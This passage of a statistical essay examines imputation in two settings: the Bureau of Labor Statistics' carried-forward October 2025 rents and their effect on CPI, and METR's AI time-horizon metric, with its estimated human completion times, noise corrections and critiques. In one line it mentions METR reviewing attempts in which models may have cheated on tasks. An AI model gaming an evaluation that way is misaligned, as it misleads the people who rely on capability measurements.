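Each month the Bureau multiplies the rent index by the sixth root of the panel's six-month change, to turn it into an average monthly change. Suppose that all rents rise by 0.25% a month. The October panel should show a six-month ratio of 1.0025⁶, and its sixth root would raise the index by 0.25%. With copied rents, the ratio is 1 and the index does not move. From November to March the index rises by the correct 0.25% a month but remains 0.25% too low. In April 2026 the Bureau surveys the October panel again and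 compares its rents with values that are really a year old. The ratio is then 1.0025¹², and

(1.0025¹²)^(1/6) = 1.0025² ≈ 1.0050.

The index rises by 0.50% in one month and returns to the correct level.

The same problem affects owners' equivalent rent, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, because the Bureau calculates it from the same sample. Fortune (2025) reported that housing costs make up more than 40% of the core index, which excludes food and energy, so a frozen rent index noticeably affects the overall inflation figure.

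### How much the copied rents lowered inflation

The November CPI came out on December 18. MNI's *US Inflation Insight* (2025) puts 12-month inflation at 2.74%, below the median forecast of 3.05%, and core inflation at 2.63%, below the median forecast of 2.98%. The economist Diane Swonk told Fortune that she had expected some cooling, but that a fall this large "seems a little bit too much". Econbrowser's *Mysteries of the CPI Release* found that the core index was at the edge of a simple statistical model's 95% prediction range.

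In May 2026 Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of the Bureau of Labor Statistics published what amounts to a sensitivity analysis, recalculating the rent indexes using other methods to fill in the missing October data. The table shows the resulting 12-month inflation rates for January 2026.

| How October rents are filled in | Rent | Owners' equivalent rent |
|---|---|---|
| April rents copied (published index) | 2.84% | 3.26% |
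| November's change used for October | 3.09% | 3.61% |
| Average of September's and November's changes | 3.11% | 3.54% |
| Same panel's average change since April 2021 | 3.29% | 3.69% |
| Random changes based on past rents | 3.35% | 3.74% |
| The same, adjusted for the ageing of homes | 3.39% | 3.86% |

From October to March, published inflation was lower than every alternative, by 0.25 to 0.55 percentage points for rent and 0.28 to 0.61 points for owners' equivalent rent. In April, when the Bureau surveyed the panel again, all the versions were within about 0.02 points of each other.

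The April data also suggest which alternatives were closest. The published rent index rose 0.49% that month, covering both the October and April changes. If the panel's rents rose equally fast in both halves of the year, October's part was about 0.24%, almost exactly what Bowman and Brown got by using November's change. The same calculation for owners' equivalent rent gives about 0.23%, slightly below all their alternatives. The estimates based on data since 2021 were probably too high, because they include years when rents were rising faster.

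An error of about 0.25 points in rent, which makes up roughly 40% of the core index, lowers core inflation by about 0.1 points. Before the December data came out, the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank, had estimated that the rent problem would lower both overall and core 12-month inflation by around 0.1 points until April.

The copied rents therefore explain less than a third of the gap between November core inflation and the forecasts. CEPR suggested two other reasons. The Bureau had collected prices only in the second half of November, when many shops hold sales, and it had limited data on health insurance. CEPR attributed all these problems to the lack of data, not to any deliberate attempt to lower the figure.

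### The Bureau's choice of method

The Bureau acknowledged that rents were unlikely to have stayed the same in October. It copied them anyway, explaining that its published rules already prescribed this when no other data were available and that a new method chosen at the last minute might have looked like manipulation. It added that a new method would have required changing and testing its software, and that a change of this size would have required public notice and comment. It also ruled out asking people in November about October prices, because its surveys do not rely on respondents' memory and its staff could not collect two months of data in two weeks.

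The argument about manipulation is a good one. The majority in *Utah v. Evans* was reassured that officials could hardly know in advance which states would benefit from imputation. An agency that invents a new rule after seeing that the old one gives a low inflation figure already knows what effect the change will have. But the Bureau could have followed its rule and also printed an unofficial estimate beside the result. An estimate that repeated September's rent change would have required no new data, and Bowman and Brown later published several such unofficial estimates, clearly marked as research.

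The Bureau left the October index blank in its tables and calculated most annual averages for 2025 from 11 months. For seasonal adjustment, which removes regular yearly patterns from the data, it filled October with the geometric mean of the September and November indexes. Using different methods is defensible because the calculations have different purposes, but a reader who sees only the blank could easily assume that the Bureau used no October value at all.

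### What the Bureau told users

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Questions and answers on the 2025 federal government shutdown impact* (2025) directed users to an explanation on December 17, the day before the November figures came out. The investor column *CPI Turns Messy as Shutdown Distorts the Inflation Signal* quotes an early version, which said the Bureau had carried survey data forward from September "in accordance with normal procedures". That passage did not mention that the October rents came from April, or that this would keep the index too low for months. Haver Analytics' *A Dodgy CPI Rent Reading for November* (2026) says the assumption of no change was unreported at first and that later clarifications from the Bureau confirmed it.

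The current version of the page is much better. It explains where the rents came from, warns that carrying prices forward may underestimate inflation when prices are rising, and gives April 2026 as the date of the correction. With that information, users can make their own adjustments. The Cleveland Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, replaced the missing October inflation rates in its forecasting model with the model's own estimates and published an explanation.

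The opening of the January 2026 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) reports 12-month inflation of 2.4% and a 0.2% monthly rise in housing costs, without mentioning the copied rents. The April edition opens with a 0.6% rise in housing costs. Most people see only these headline figures, and a reader who compared them might conclude that rents had suddenly accelerated, although much of the difference was the delayed October increase.

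Critics who say disclosed imputation can still mislead are therefore right about the October rents. The error had a known direction and a predictable end date, so one sentence beside the headline would have been enough to warn readers. Their case is weaker for different-cell imputation. Its share has quadrupled, but nobody has shown that it biases the national inflation estimate.

No one would have noticed the October problem from the published imputation rates, which cover goods and services but not rents. The row for October 2025, when the Bureau carried every survey price forward, contains only dashes, and the share of prices carried forward is zero in every later month.

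## METR's time horizon and its estimated human completion times

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help. It is best known for a chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that METR predicts the model will complete at a given rate, usually 50%. METR has measured the models' successes and failures by running them on tasks, but it has measured only some of the human completion times and estimated the rest, including most of those for its longest tasks. Like the Bureau of Labor Statistics, METR discloses that it uses estimates, but someone who looks only at the chart could easily miss this.

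### From test results to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One of them, which takes people about an hour, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another. RE-Bench has seven machine learning research problems. SWAA (software atomic actions) has 66 tasks that people finish in seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.

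Each model attempted each task about eight times. METR now uses six attempts, according to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score into a success or a failure. Its staff also review attempts in which the model may have cheated.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results:

P = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

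Here P is the predicted probability that the model succeeds at a task, and t is the task's human completion time. The function σ turns any number into a probability. METR chooses the h and β that best fit each model's results. The value of h is the model's 50% time horizon, because the formula gives σ(0) = 0.5 when t equals h. The value of β determines how steeply P falls as tasks get longer.

In the following invented example, a model attempts five tasks eight times each.

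| Human completion time (minutes) | Successes out of 8 | Observed success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 88% |
| 30 | 6 | 75% | 73% |
| 90 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 270 | 2 | 25% | 27% |
| 810 | 1 | 13% | 12% |

With natural logarithms, the best fit is h = 90 minutes and β = 0.92. For the 30-minute task, the curve gives σ(0.92 × (log 90 − log 30)) = σ(1.01) = 0.73. The model's 80% time horizon is 20 minutes, where the curve reaches 80%. METR's actual calculation also gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

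A time horizon of 90 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon does not necessarily have an even chance at every 90-minute task. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

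The formula treats t as exact, whether METR timed someone or estimated the value. To calculate the confidence interval around a horizon, Kwa and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks and the model's attempts but did not vary the human times. The interval therefore has no counterpart to the between-imputation variance in Rubin's rule, which accounts for uncertainty about imputed values.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

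### How METR times people

METR calls a timed human attempt a baseline. For HCAST, it hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They worked in the same computer environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks in a web application that could time answers of a second or two.

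If several people succeed at a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people take one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 3.3 hours. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, said on Daniel Filan's podcast that some people take much longer than others and that METR did not want their times to dominate the result (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). Kwa and colleagues add that the geometric mean predicts the models' performance better than the ordinary average does.

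For RE-Bench, METR instead fixed the time in advance and measured the score. It gave people eight hours for each problem and asked them to get the best score they could. It then set the human completion time at eight hours and counted a model as successful if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Even a carefully measured completion time depends on who does the task. In a small experiment with METR's own software, its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer.

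METR leaves failed attempts out of the mean. Some people failed because they lacked the right expertise or gave up for unclear reasons, so their failures are little evidence of how hard the task is for a model. But leaving them out also biases the times downwards, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an extreme example, in which one task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100, with all times in each range equally likely. If everyone stops after eight hours, the successful attempts at both tasks will have a geometric mean of about 4 hours. Without the limit, the geometric means would be about 4.8 and 39 hours.

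Rein told Filan that METR could include the failures by using survival analysis, a method from medicine for cases where researchers know only that something had not happened by a certain time. This would require more attempts at each task than METR had.

### Why long tasks lack baselines

A task has no baseline if nobody completed it under METR's conditions. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks, but in 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. On the longer tasks, they often failed more than half the time.

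The payment scheme contributed to this. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, although some HCAST tasks take much longer. Because METR paid for success, a contractor who was stuck could often earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and starting another task. METR calculated a time horizon for the contractors in the same way as for the models and got only about an hour and a half. It considers this artificially low because the incentives caused many of the failures.

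Some tasks also require rare expertise. In Rein's example, the solver must find two inputs that produce the same code under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short code. The solver has to know the published attacks and adapt one of them. Rein thought METR had no baseline for this task and had only estimated how long it would take a human.

Cost is another obstacle. In a reply to the task contributor, one of the paper's authors wrote that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining. If that sum paid for all 2,529 hours, each hour cost about $60. At that rate, three successful attempts at a 40-hour task would cost about $14,000 if half of all attempts failed after the full 40 hours, because METR would have to pay for 240 hours. The author wished METR had baselines for every task but doubted it ever would.

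The longer a task takes a human, the less likely METR is to have a measured time for it. In statistical terms, the human times are missing not at random, so METR could not safely fill the gaps with the average of its measured times.

### How METR estimates the missing times

METR's researchers estimate each missing time individually. Kwa and colleagues say in a footnote that they used information including the length of quality assurance runs and of similar tasks with successful baselines. In a quality assurance run, someone does a task to check that it works, under less strict conditions than a baseline. The current chart page also mentions estimates by human experts.

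METR confirmed that every task was possible by having at least one person complete it, often a member of its own staff. So for many of the tasks with estimated times, someone did the work, but METR did not consider their time reliable enough to count as a baseline. Such a time is still better evidence than a guess by someone who has only read the instructions.

Estimating a task's length from a similar task resembles the Census Bureau's hot-deck imputation, but the Bureau has a rule that determines which address to copy. METR's footnote lists some of the information its researchers used, but not how they chose a similar task or how much weight they gave each source. Two researchers could follow the footnote, and one could estimate 10 hours for a task and the other 18. The times METR filled in are estimates, but not imputed values in the strict sense, because no stated rule produced them.

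### How many times are estimates

The paper states that 148 of its 169 tasks had human baselines and 21 relied on researchers' estimates. (Elsewhere it gives the total as 170.) All 21 estimates were for HCAST tasks. They made up 22% of the HCAST times and 12% of the times overall.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version with 228 tasks. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 old tasks, and changed the human times of 26 others. The announcement also gives how many tasks of eight hours or more have baselines.

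| | Original version (March 2025) | Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| With a human baseline | 6 | 5 |
| With an estimated time | 8 | 26 |
| Estimated share of these long tasks | 57% | 84% |

If 8 of the original 21 estimates were for long tasks, the other 13 were for shorter ones, so METR estimated completion times for about 8% of the shorter tasks and 57% of the long ones. In the revision, METR more than doubled the number of long tasks without adding any baselines for them.

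Long tasks matter more as models improve, because a model's horizon depends most on tasks near the length where it starts to fail. In March 2025 the best models had horizons of less than two hours, and METR had timed people on most tasks of about that length. By February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports these figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and warns against taking the 12 hours literally, because there are few very long tasks and they more often have "guesstimated" human times.

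Cotra's other reason for caution is that the test had become too easy. Of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once, which left few tasks that could show its limits. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the whole task set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

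METR has also acknowledged that errors in the human times could matter. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which tests the method's assumptions, expresses the least certainty about noise in the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, found that this uncertainty affected the horizons of individual models more than the rate at which horizons double.

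### A contributor's pay

The contributor who wrote the HCAST task had to recruit and manage a tester for it. None of METR's baseliners completed the task, so METR's main source for its length was the hours the tester reported, according to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. Both the contributor and the tester earned more if the tester reported more hours.

The contributor says they were completely honest and have great trust in the tester, so the account is evidence of a bad incentive but not of an exaggerated time. METR may have adjusted for the incentive, which the contributor considers one possible reason why removing all the estimated tasks barely changed the trend in the 2025 data.

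The contributor trusts the estimates for this task least. METR's data file lists the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. At least one of these must be wrong if "easy" and "hard" refer to how long the work takes. METR could have caught the mistake by comparing the two entries, without timing anyone.

The baseliners had the opposite incentive, because they earned bonuses for working fast. If anything, their measured times are likely to be too short, while the times reported by paid testers are likely to be too long. Since METR has baselines mostly for short tasks and estimates mostly for long ones, the two biases could exaggerate the difference in length between short and long tasks. The contributor describes only one task, so it is unclear how many estimates came from testers paid this way.

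METR could remove the incentive by paying testers a fixed fee, or by paying for recorded hours as it did for the baseliners. It could also publish the tester's reported time next to its own estimate, so readers could see any adjustment.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of its evaluation on November 20, 2026. It includes much longer tasks and open-ended ones where success depends on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

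Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about a work week. The length of the tasks that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The earlier Time Horizon 1.1 estimate was 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023.

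The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. An accurate human completion time would not be enough to calculate a time horizon for tasks like these, because someone must also decide what counts as success.

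The update has an appendix called "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining", so METR evidently still uses both estimates and timed attempts to set task difficulty. Estimates probably remain important for the longest tasks, because a work week is about five times the longest period for which METR paid its original baseliners, and longer tasks cost more to baseline. A one-week horizon would be a claim about how long people take to work in a range where even METR's earlier, shorter tasks mostly lacked baselines.

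### Where METR discloses the estimates

METR has disclosed its use of estimates since the first paper, but the amount of detail varies a great deal from place to place.

| Place | Information about the human times |
|---|---|
| Abstract of the 2025 paper | METR "timed humans" on the three sets of tasks; no mention of estimates |
| Caption of the paper's main chart | Task length is "measured by how long they take human professionals" |
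| Main text and appendix of the paper | 21 HCAST tasks have estimated times; a footnote describes the sources |
| January 2026 announcement | METR measured only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest |
| Public data file | The time for each task, and whether it comes from a baseline or an estimate |
| Definition above the current chart | Task duration is "measured by human expert completion time" |
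| Explanation below the current chart | Some times come from experts' estimates or quality assurance tests; no number given |

The data file is the most useful disclosure because it lets outsiders remove the estimated tasks and repeat the analysis, as the contributor did. Heshmati and Tsionas did not give their readers this opportunity. METR also publishes its analysis code.

Someone who reads only the chart and the definition above it would reasonably conclude that METR had timed people on every task. The explanation below the chart corrects this, but it says that METR timed people for "the majority" of tasks. That is true of the whole set but not of tasks of eight hours or more, which matter most for the newest models. Another graph on the page shows each task as a point, but the colours show the model's success rate, not whether the task's human completion time was measured or estimated.

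Some accounts by others do not explain that some of the human times are estimates. *METR Time Horizons*, a page where the research group Epoch AI republishes METR's results, attributes the human times to baselining experiments and does not mention estimates. Newsroom America reports that people had completed all the tasks and that METR had scored difficulty by how long the testers took. The article also mentions new tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the old ones, but does not explain that an estimate may replace a timed attempt.

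METR's paper gives the number of estimated times, and its data file identifies them. The research record therefore accurately represents where the times came from, unlike the false statements in the earlier misconduct cases. The word "measured" in the captions is too strong, but the same documents correct it. A more serious problem is that METR has not explained its estimates well enough for anyone to reproduce them. METR could easily improve the chart by showing tasks with estimated times in a second colour, as Jefferson did with the conjectured returns of the first census.

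## How much METR's estimated times change its results

In 2025, one of METR's task contributors repeated METR's analysis without the estimated times, and METR and several outsiders have since tested the human times in other ways. The estimates have little effect on the measured growth rate of time horizons since 2019. The horizon of a single leading model is much less certain, and correcting for errors in the human times might shorten it by about a third.

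### Removing the estimated tasks

In May 2025, the contributor who distrusted METR's estimate for their own HCAST task ran the simplest test of how much the estimates matter. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how they rebuilt METR's analysis, reproduced its main results, and then repeated it with only the baselined tasks, which changed almost nothing. With or without the estimates, the trend suggested that models would do month-long tasks before 2030, or before 2028 counting only models since OpenAI's GPT-4o.

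The contributor offered two tentative explanations. METR's researchers may have been good at correcting for bias in their estimates, or most of the estimated tasks may have been so hard that no model succeeded at them.

The shape of METR's curve shows why the second explanation would work. Suppose METR lists a 10-hour task at 20 hours by mistake. With the slope of 0.92 from the earlier example, a model with a one-hour horizon has an 11% chance of completing a 10-hour task and a 6% chance of completing a 20-hour task. It will probably fail either way, so the mistake barely affects its fitted horizon. A model with a 12-hour horizon has a 54% chance at 10 hours and a 38% chance at 20 hours, so the same mistake affects its fitted horizon much more.

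The contributor therefore warned that the estimates might not stay harmless for the next year's models. They later commented that growth could look artificially steep if someone tested stronger models without timing more people. METR's next version came close to this, with more than twice as many long tasks but no additional baselines for them. Experts supplied the human times for 29% of that version's 228 tasks, compared with 12% in METR's original paper, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Repeating the contributor's test on this version would leave only five tasks of eight hours or more, too few to say much about a 12-hour horizon.

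### Noise in timed attempts and estimates

In March 2026 METR published an analysis by Alexander Barry that measured the noise in both timed and estimated human completion times. For timed attempts, he compared the times of people who had succeeded at the same task. For estimates, he used tasks that METR had estimated before someone completed them under timed conditions.

Barry assumed that each recorded time equals the true length of the task multiplied by a random factor. The natural logarithm of that factor follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. He found s = 0.78 for a single timed attempt and s = 1.05 for an estimate. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, so 80% of recorded times should lie within a factor of exp(1.28s) of the true length:

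timed attempt: exp(1.28 × 0.78) ≈ 2.7

estimate: exp(1.28 × 1.05) ≈ 3.8

Barry rounds these to 3 and 4. If a task truly takes 10 hours, one estimate in five will be below 2.6 hours or above 38.

One person's time is thus only a little more reliable than a researcher's estimate. Timing people helps mainly because METR can average several attempts. With three successes, s falls to 0.78/√3 = 0.45, and 80% of the averages lie within a factor of 1.8.

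A statistician who works with METR gave a rougher figure in a comment on *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026). They recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimated and a baseline time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of the baseline. This fits Barry's numbers. If each estimate is compared with a single timed attempt, their combined noise is √(1.05² + 0.78²) = 1.31, and 60% of the pairs should agree within a factor of 3.

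Barry could check only the estimates for tasks that someone had completed under timed conditions. Most of the longest tasks have no timed completion, and METR's estimates for them may be less accurate. His model also assumes that the estimates are right on average. If testers overstated their hours because METR paid them more for doing so, the estimates would be too high on average, and a calculation that covers only random error would not account for this.

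### How random errors lengthen a leading model's horizon

Random errors make some task times too long and others too short, but they can still cause problems because the longest recorded times in any noisy data set are more likely to be overestimates.

Suppose 30 tasks take 5 hours each and 6 tasks take 20 hours each. A researcher estimates double the real time for a third of each group, half the real time for another third, and the correct time for the rest. The researcher will list 12 tasks at 10 hours, 10 of which really take 5 hours. A model that always succeeds at 5-hour tasks and always fails at 20-hour tasks will succeed at 10 of those 12, so it will appear able to do most 10-hour tasks even though no task in the set takes 10 hours.

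Barry expected this effect to be strongest for the best models, whose horizons are near the top of METR's range. To estimate its size, he used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). Since an analyst can't remove the noise from the human times, they add more, see how the result changes, and project that change backwards to estimate the result without noise.

For each level of extra noise, λ, Barry made 200 copies of the data and multiplied the human times in each copy by random factors. At λ = 1, the extra noise is as large as the noise he believed the data already contained. He gave estimates more noise than baselines, and left the SWAA tasks unchanged because METR had timed them differently and they hardly affect the result. He then calculated the model's horizon from every copy and fitted

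H(λ) = H(0) × exp(bλ),

where H(0) is the published horizon and b describes how quickly the horizon grows with noise. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate of the horizon without any noise.

The published horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes. The noise-free estimate was 36% lower, at 7 hours and 38 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.45, so adding the same amount of noise again would raise the horizon to almost 19 hours on average.

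The extrapolation is uncertain because no data exist for negative values of λ. Even in the simulations, the 95% range for Opus 4.6 at about λ = 1 went from no change to a rise of 150%. Reversing a 150% rise means dividing by 2.5, a fall of 60%. Barry concluded that correcting for noise could shorten the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but that he could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the noise made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon, which agrees with the contributor's earlier result.

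The 80% horizon moves the other way. It depends more on tasks that take longer than the short times METR lists, because a model's unexpected failures at these tasks lower the curve. Barry thought 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer.

Noise in the human times is only one of several things that affect the result for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
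| Published result | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Human times adjusted for noise | 7 h 38 min |
| Tasks with public instructions and solutions removed | 7 h 11 min |
| Public tasks removed and human times adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row looks odd because giving the model extra successes shortens its horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, so it reaches 50% later. Extra successes make the curve steeper again. Barry also tried a curve with the same slope for every model, and it predicted held-out results better than METR's curve did. That version already gave Opus 4.6 a much lower horizon, so the noise adjustment lowered it by only 6%, to 7 hours and 51 minutes. A horizon of seven or eight hours therefore seems a better reading of the full data than 12. All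 the values in the table are inside METR's published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, although the last is close to the lower end.

The SIMEX adjustment covers noise in both timed attempts and estimates, so it does not isolate the effect of the estimates. But METR had estimated the times for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By Barry's figures, those estimates account for at least 90% of the noise (measured as variance) in the long tasks' times.

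In a simpler test, Barry changed every human time above eight hours to exactly eight. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, but some stayed above eight hours. He took this as a sign that the long horizons were not due to a few tasks with wildly exaggerated times. That is reasonable, but a horizon longer than every task in the data comes from extending the curve beyond those tasks. The cap also does not correct smaller errors, such as a two-hour task that METR lists at six hours.

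### Uncertain times and failed attempts

METR calculates its confidence intervals as if every human time were exact. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 29, 2026 accounted for three things that METR had left out: the uncertainty from having only a few attempts at each task, the uncertainty in the estimated times, and people's failed attempts. AI wrote nearly all the code, which is public.

Including the uncertainty in the human times made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider. The increase is modest because METR's intervals were already wide and random errors across many tasks partly cancel out. If the two sources of uncertainty are independent, the squares of their widths add, so the human times alone would give an interval a little over half as wide as METR's (√(1 + 0.55²) ≈ 1.14).

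A systematic error would change the results more. ErnestScribbler calculated that if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Barry's figure for timed attempts implies a similar spread between people, a factor of exp(0.78) ≈ 2.2.

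Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47% because it increases the estimated task times. Barry's correction works in the opposite direction, shortening the horizons of leading AI models. He left out failed attempts because including them would have required a different statistical model. The true effect of counting them depends on why people failed.

Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

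### Human time and difficulty

Even a perfectly measured human time may poorly predict how hard a task is for AI. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption with data on 228 tasks and 26 models. When they let the relationship between human time and difficulty bend to fit the models' results, it predicted held-out results better than a straight line did.

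Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Accounting for this substantially changed the estimated horizons of six older models, in some cases moving them outside METR's confidence intervals, but made little difference for the strongest models.

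A possible reason is that much of the recorded time has nothing to do with the task itself, which would make it a poor predictor of difficulty. METR staff watched recordings of 50 timed attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Nguyen and Fithian assumed that the human times are accurate without testing this. They also did not challenge the exponential growth of time horizons.

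### The trend and the individual horizons

The trend is more robust than the horizons because it depends on ratios between them. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon. They also argued that the forecast would still hold if the human times were wrong by a factor of 10. A tenfold error equals about 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling it would shift the forecast by about two years.

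Errors that grow with task length do affect the slope. In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa argued that these errors would not change the doubling time much, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of 13.3 doublings. If METR's overestimates had grown with task length, reaching a factor of two for the longest tasks, the true range would be 12.3 doublings, and a doubling time of 7 months would really be about 7.6 months.

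This defence works for the whole period since 2019 but is weaker for a single year. Suppose the best horizon rises from 2 to 12 hours in ten months, which is 2.6 doublings, or one every 3.9 months. If the final horizon should have been 6 hours, there were only 1.6 doublings, or one every 6.3 months. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out this problem. Most of the longer tasks lack baselines, so a systematic error in the estimates could have misled METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

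Forecasts are even less certain. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data and found that they matched past results equally well but gave different forecasts. Assuming steady exponential growth, he estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval: 3.7 to 5.1 months). He warned that this interval was too narrow because he had treated the human times as known.

The trend also depends on METR's definition of a horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest tasks that a model completes more reliably than METR's human baseliners. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's over the same period. It relies heavily on how often the baseliners failed, which METR considers a poor measure of what they could do.

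### Witkin's critique

Nathan Witkin makes the harshest criticism of the human times in *Against the METR graph*, a January 2026 essay that the news site Transformer republished in edited form. He concludes that METR's graph "cannot be saved". He also objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that models may have memorised published solutions, but he considers the human times the most serious problem.

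Witkin first objects that METR timed too few people, all from one social circle, to show how long a task takes "humans". He divides 286 successful attempts by 97 HCAST tasks to get about three per task, and notes that METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. He is right about the word "humans", because METR's times describe a certain group of skilled contractors, and labeling them that way on the chart would be more accurate.

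Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, at $50 to $100 plus bonuses. Everyone who succeeded at a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task. The fastest person received a further bonus twice as large. Since only one person could win the larger bonus, he argues, everyone else had a reason to work slowly.

If a task takes four hours on average and the rate is $80 an hour, someone who succeeds in five hours earns $400 in wages and a $160 bonus, or $112 an hour. If they take six hours, they earn another $80, as Witkin says, but their average falls to about $107 an hour. They would earn more by finishing sooner and starting another task with its own bonus, provided METR had one for them. It is therefore unclear whether the payment scheme made the times too long or too short.

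As further evidence that the times are too long, Witkin cites METR's finding that the people who maintained its software were 5 to 18 times as fast as its contractors. This shows that the times depend heavily on who is doing the work, but not that the contractors' times are wrong. In the same experiment, Kwa and colleagues found that the models' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times, whereas predictions based on the maintainers' times overstated what the models could do. A model given an unfamiliar code base is more like a contractor than a maintainer.

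Witkin's last objection, that METR's confidence intervals ignore the uncertainty in the human times, is correct. He predicted that proper intervals for those times would be "enormous", and for individual tasks they are. The effect on the horizons is much smaller as long as the errors are random, as ErnestScribbler's 14% shows. Such intervals cannot correct for having timed the wrong people, so the possible factor of 2.3 supports Witkin's case better than the 14% does.

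The Transformer essay does not mention that METR estimated 21 of its human times. The statistician who commented on Moss's post was surprised that critics rarely discussed this and called it one of the most straightforward limitations.

### Replies to Witkin

METR did not comment on Witkin's arguments before Transformer published them. Kwa's note from the same month addresses many of the same points without naming him. Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors, and says that other reasonable conventions for the human times could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. He had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He writes that METR did "the least work we could to establish a sufficiently robust result" because tasks and baselines were so expensive. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*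 estimates the effort at several researcher-years for an incomplete set.

The most common reply to Witkin was that errors in the human times change the scale of the graph but not the trend. He answered that the errors are unlikely to be the same for all tasks. Specialists might finish long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, but they could not save much time on very short ones. The difference in human times between long and short tasks would then be smaller, and progress would be slower than METR reports.

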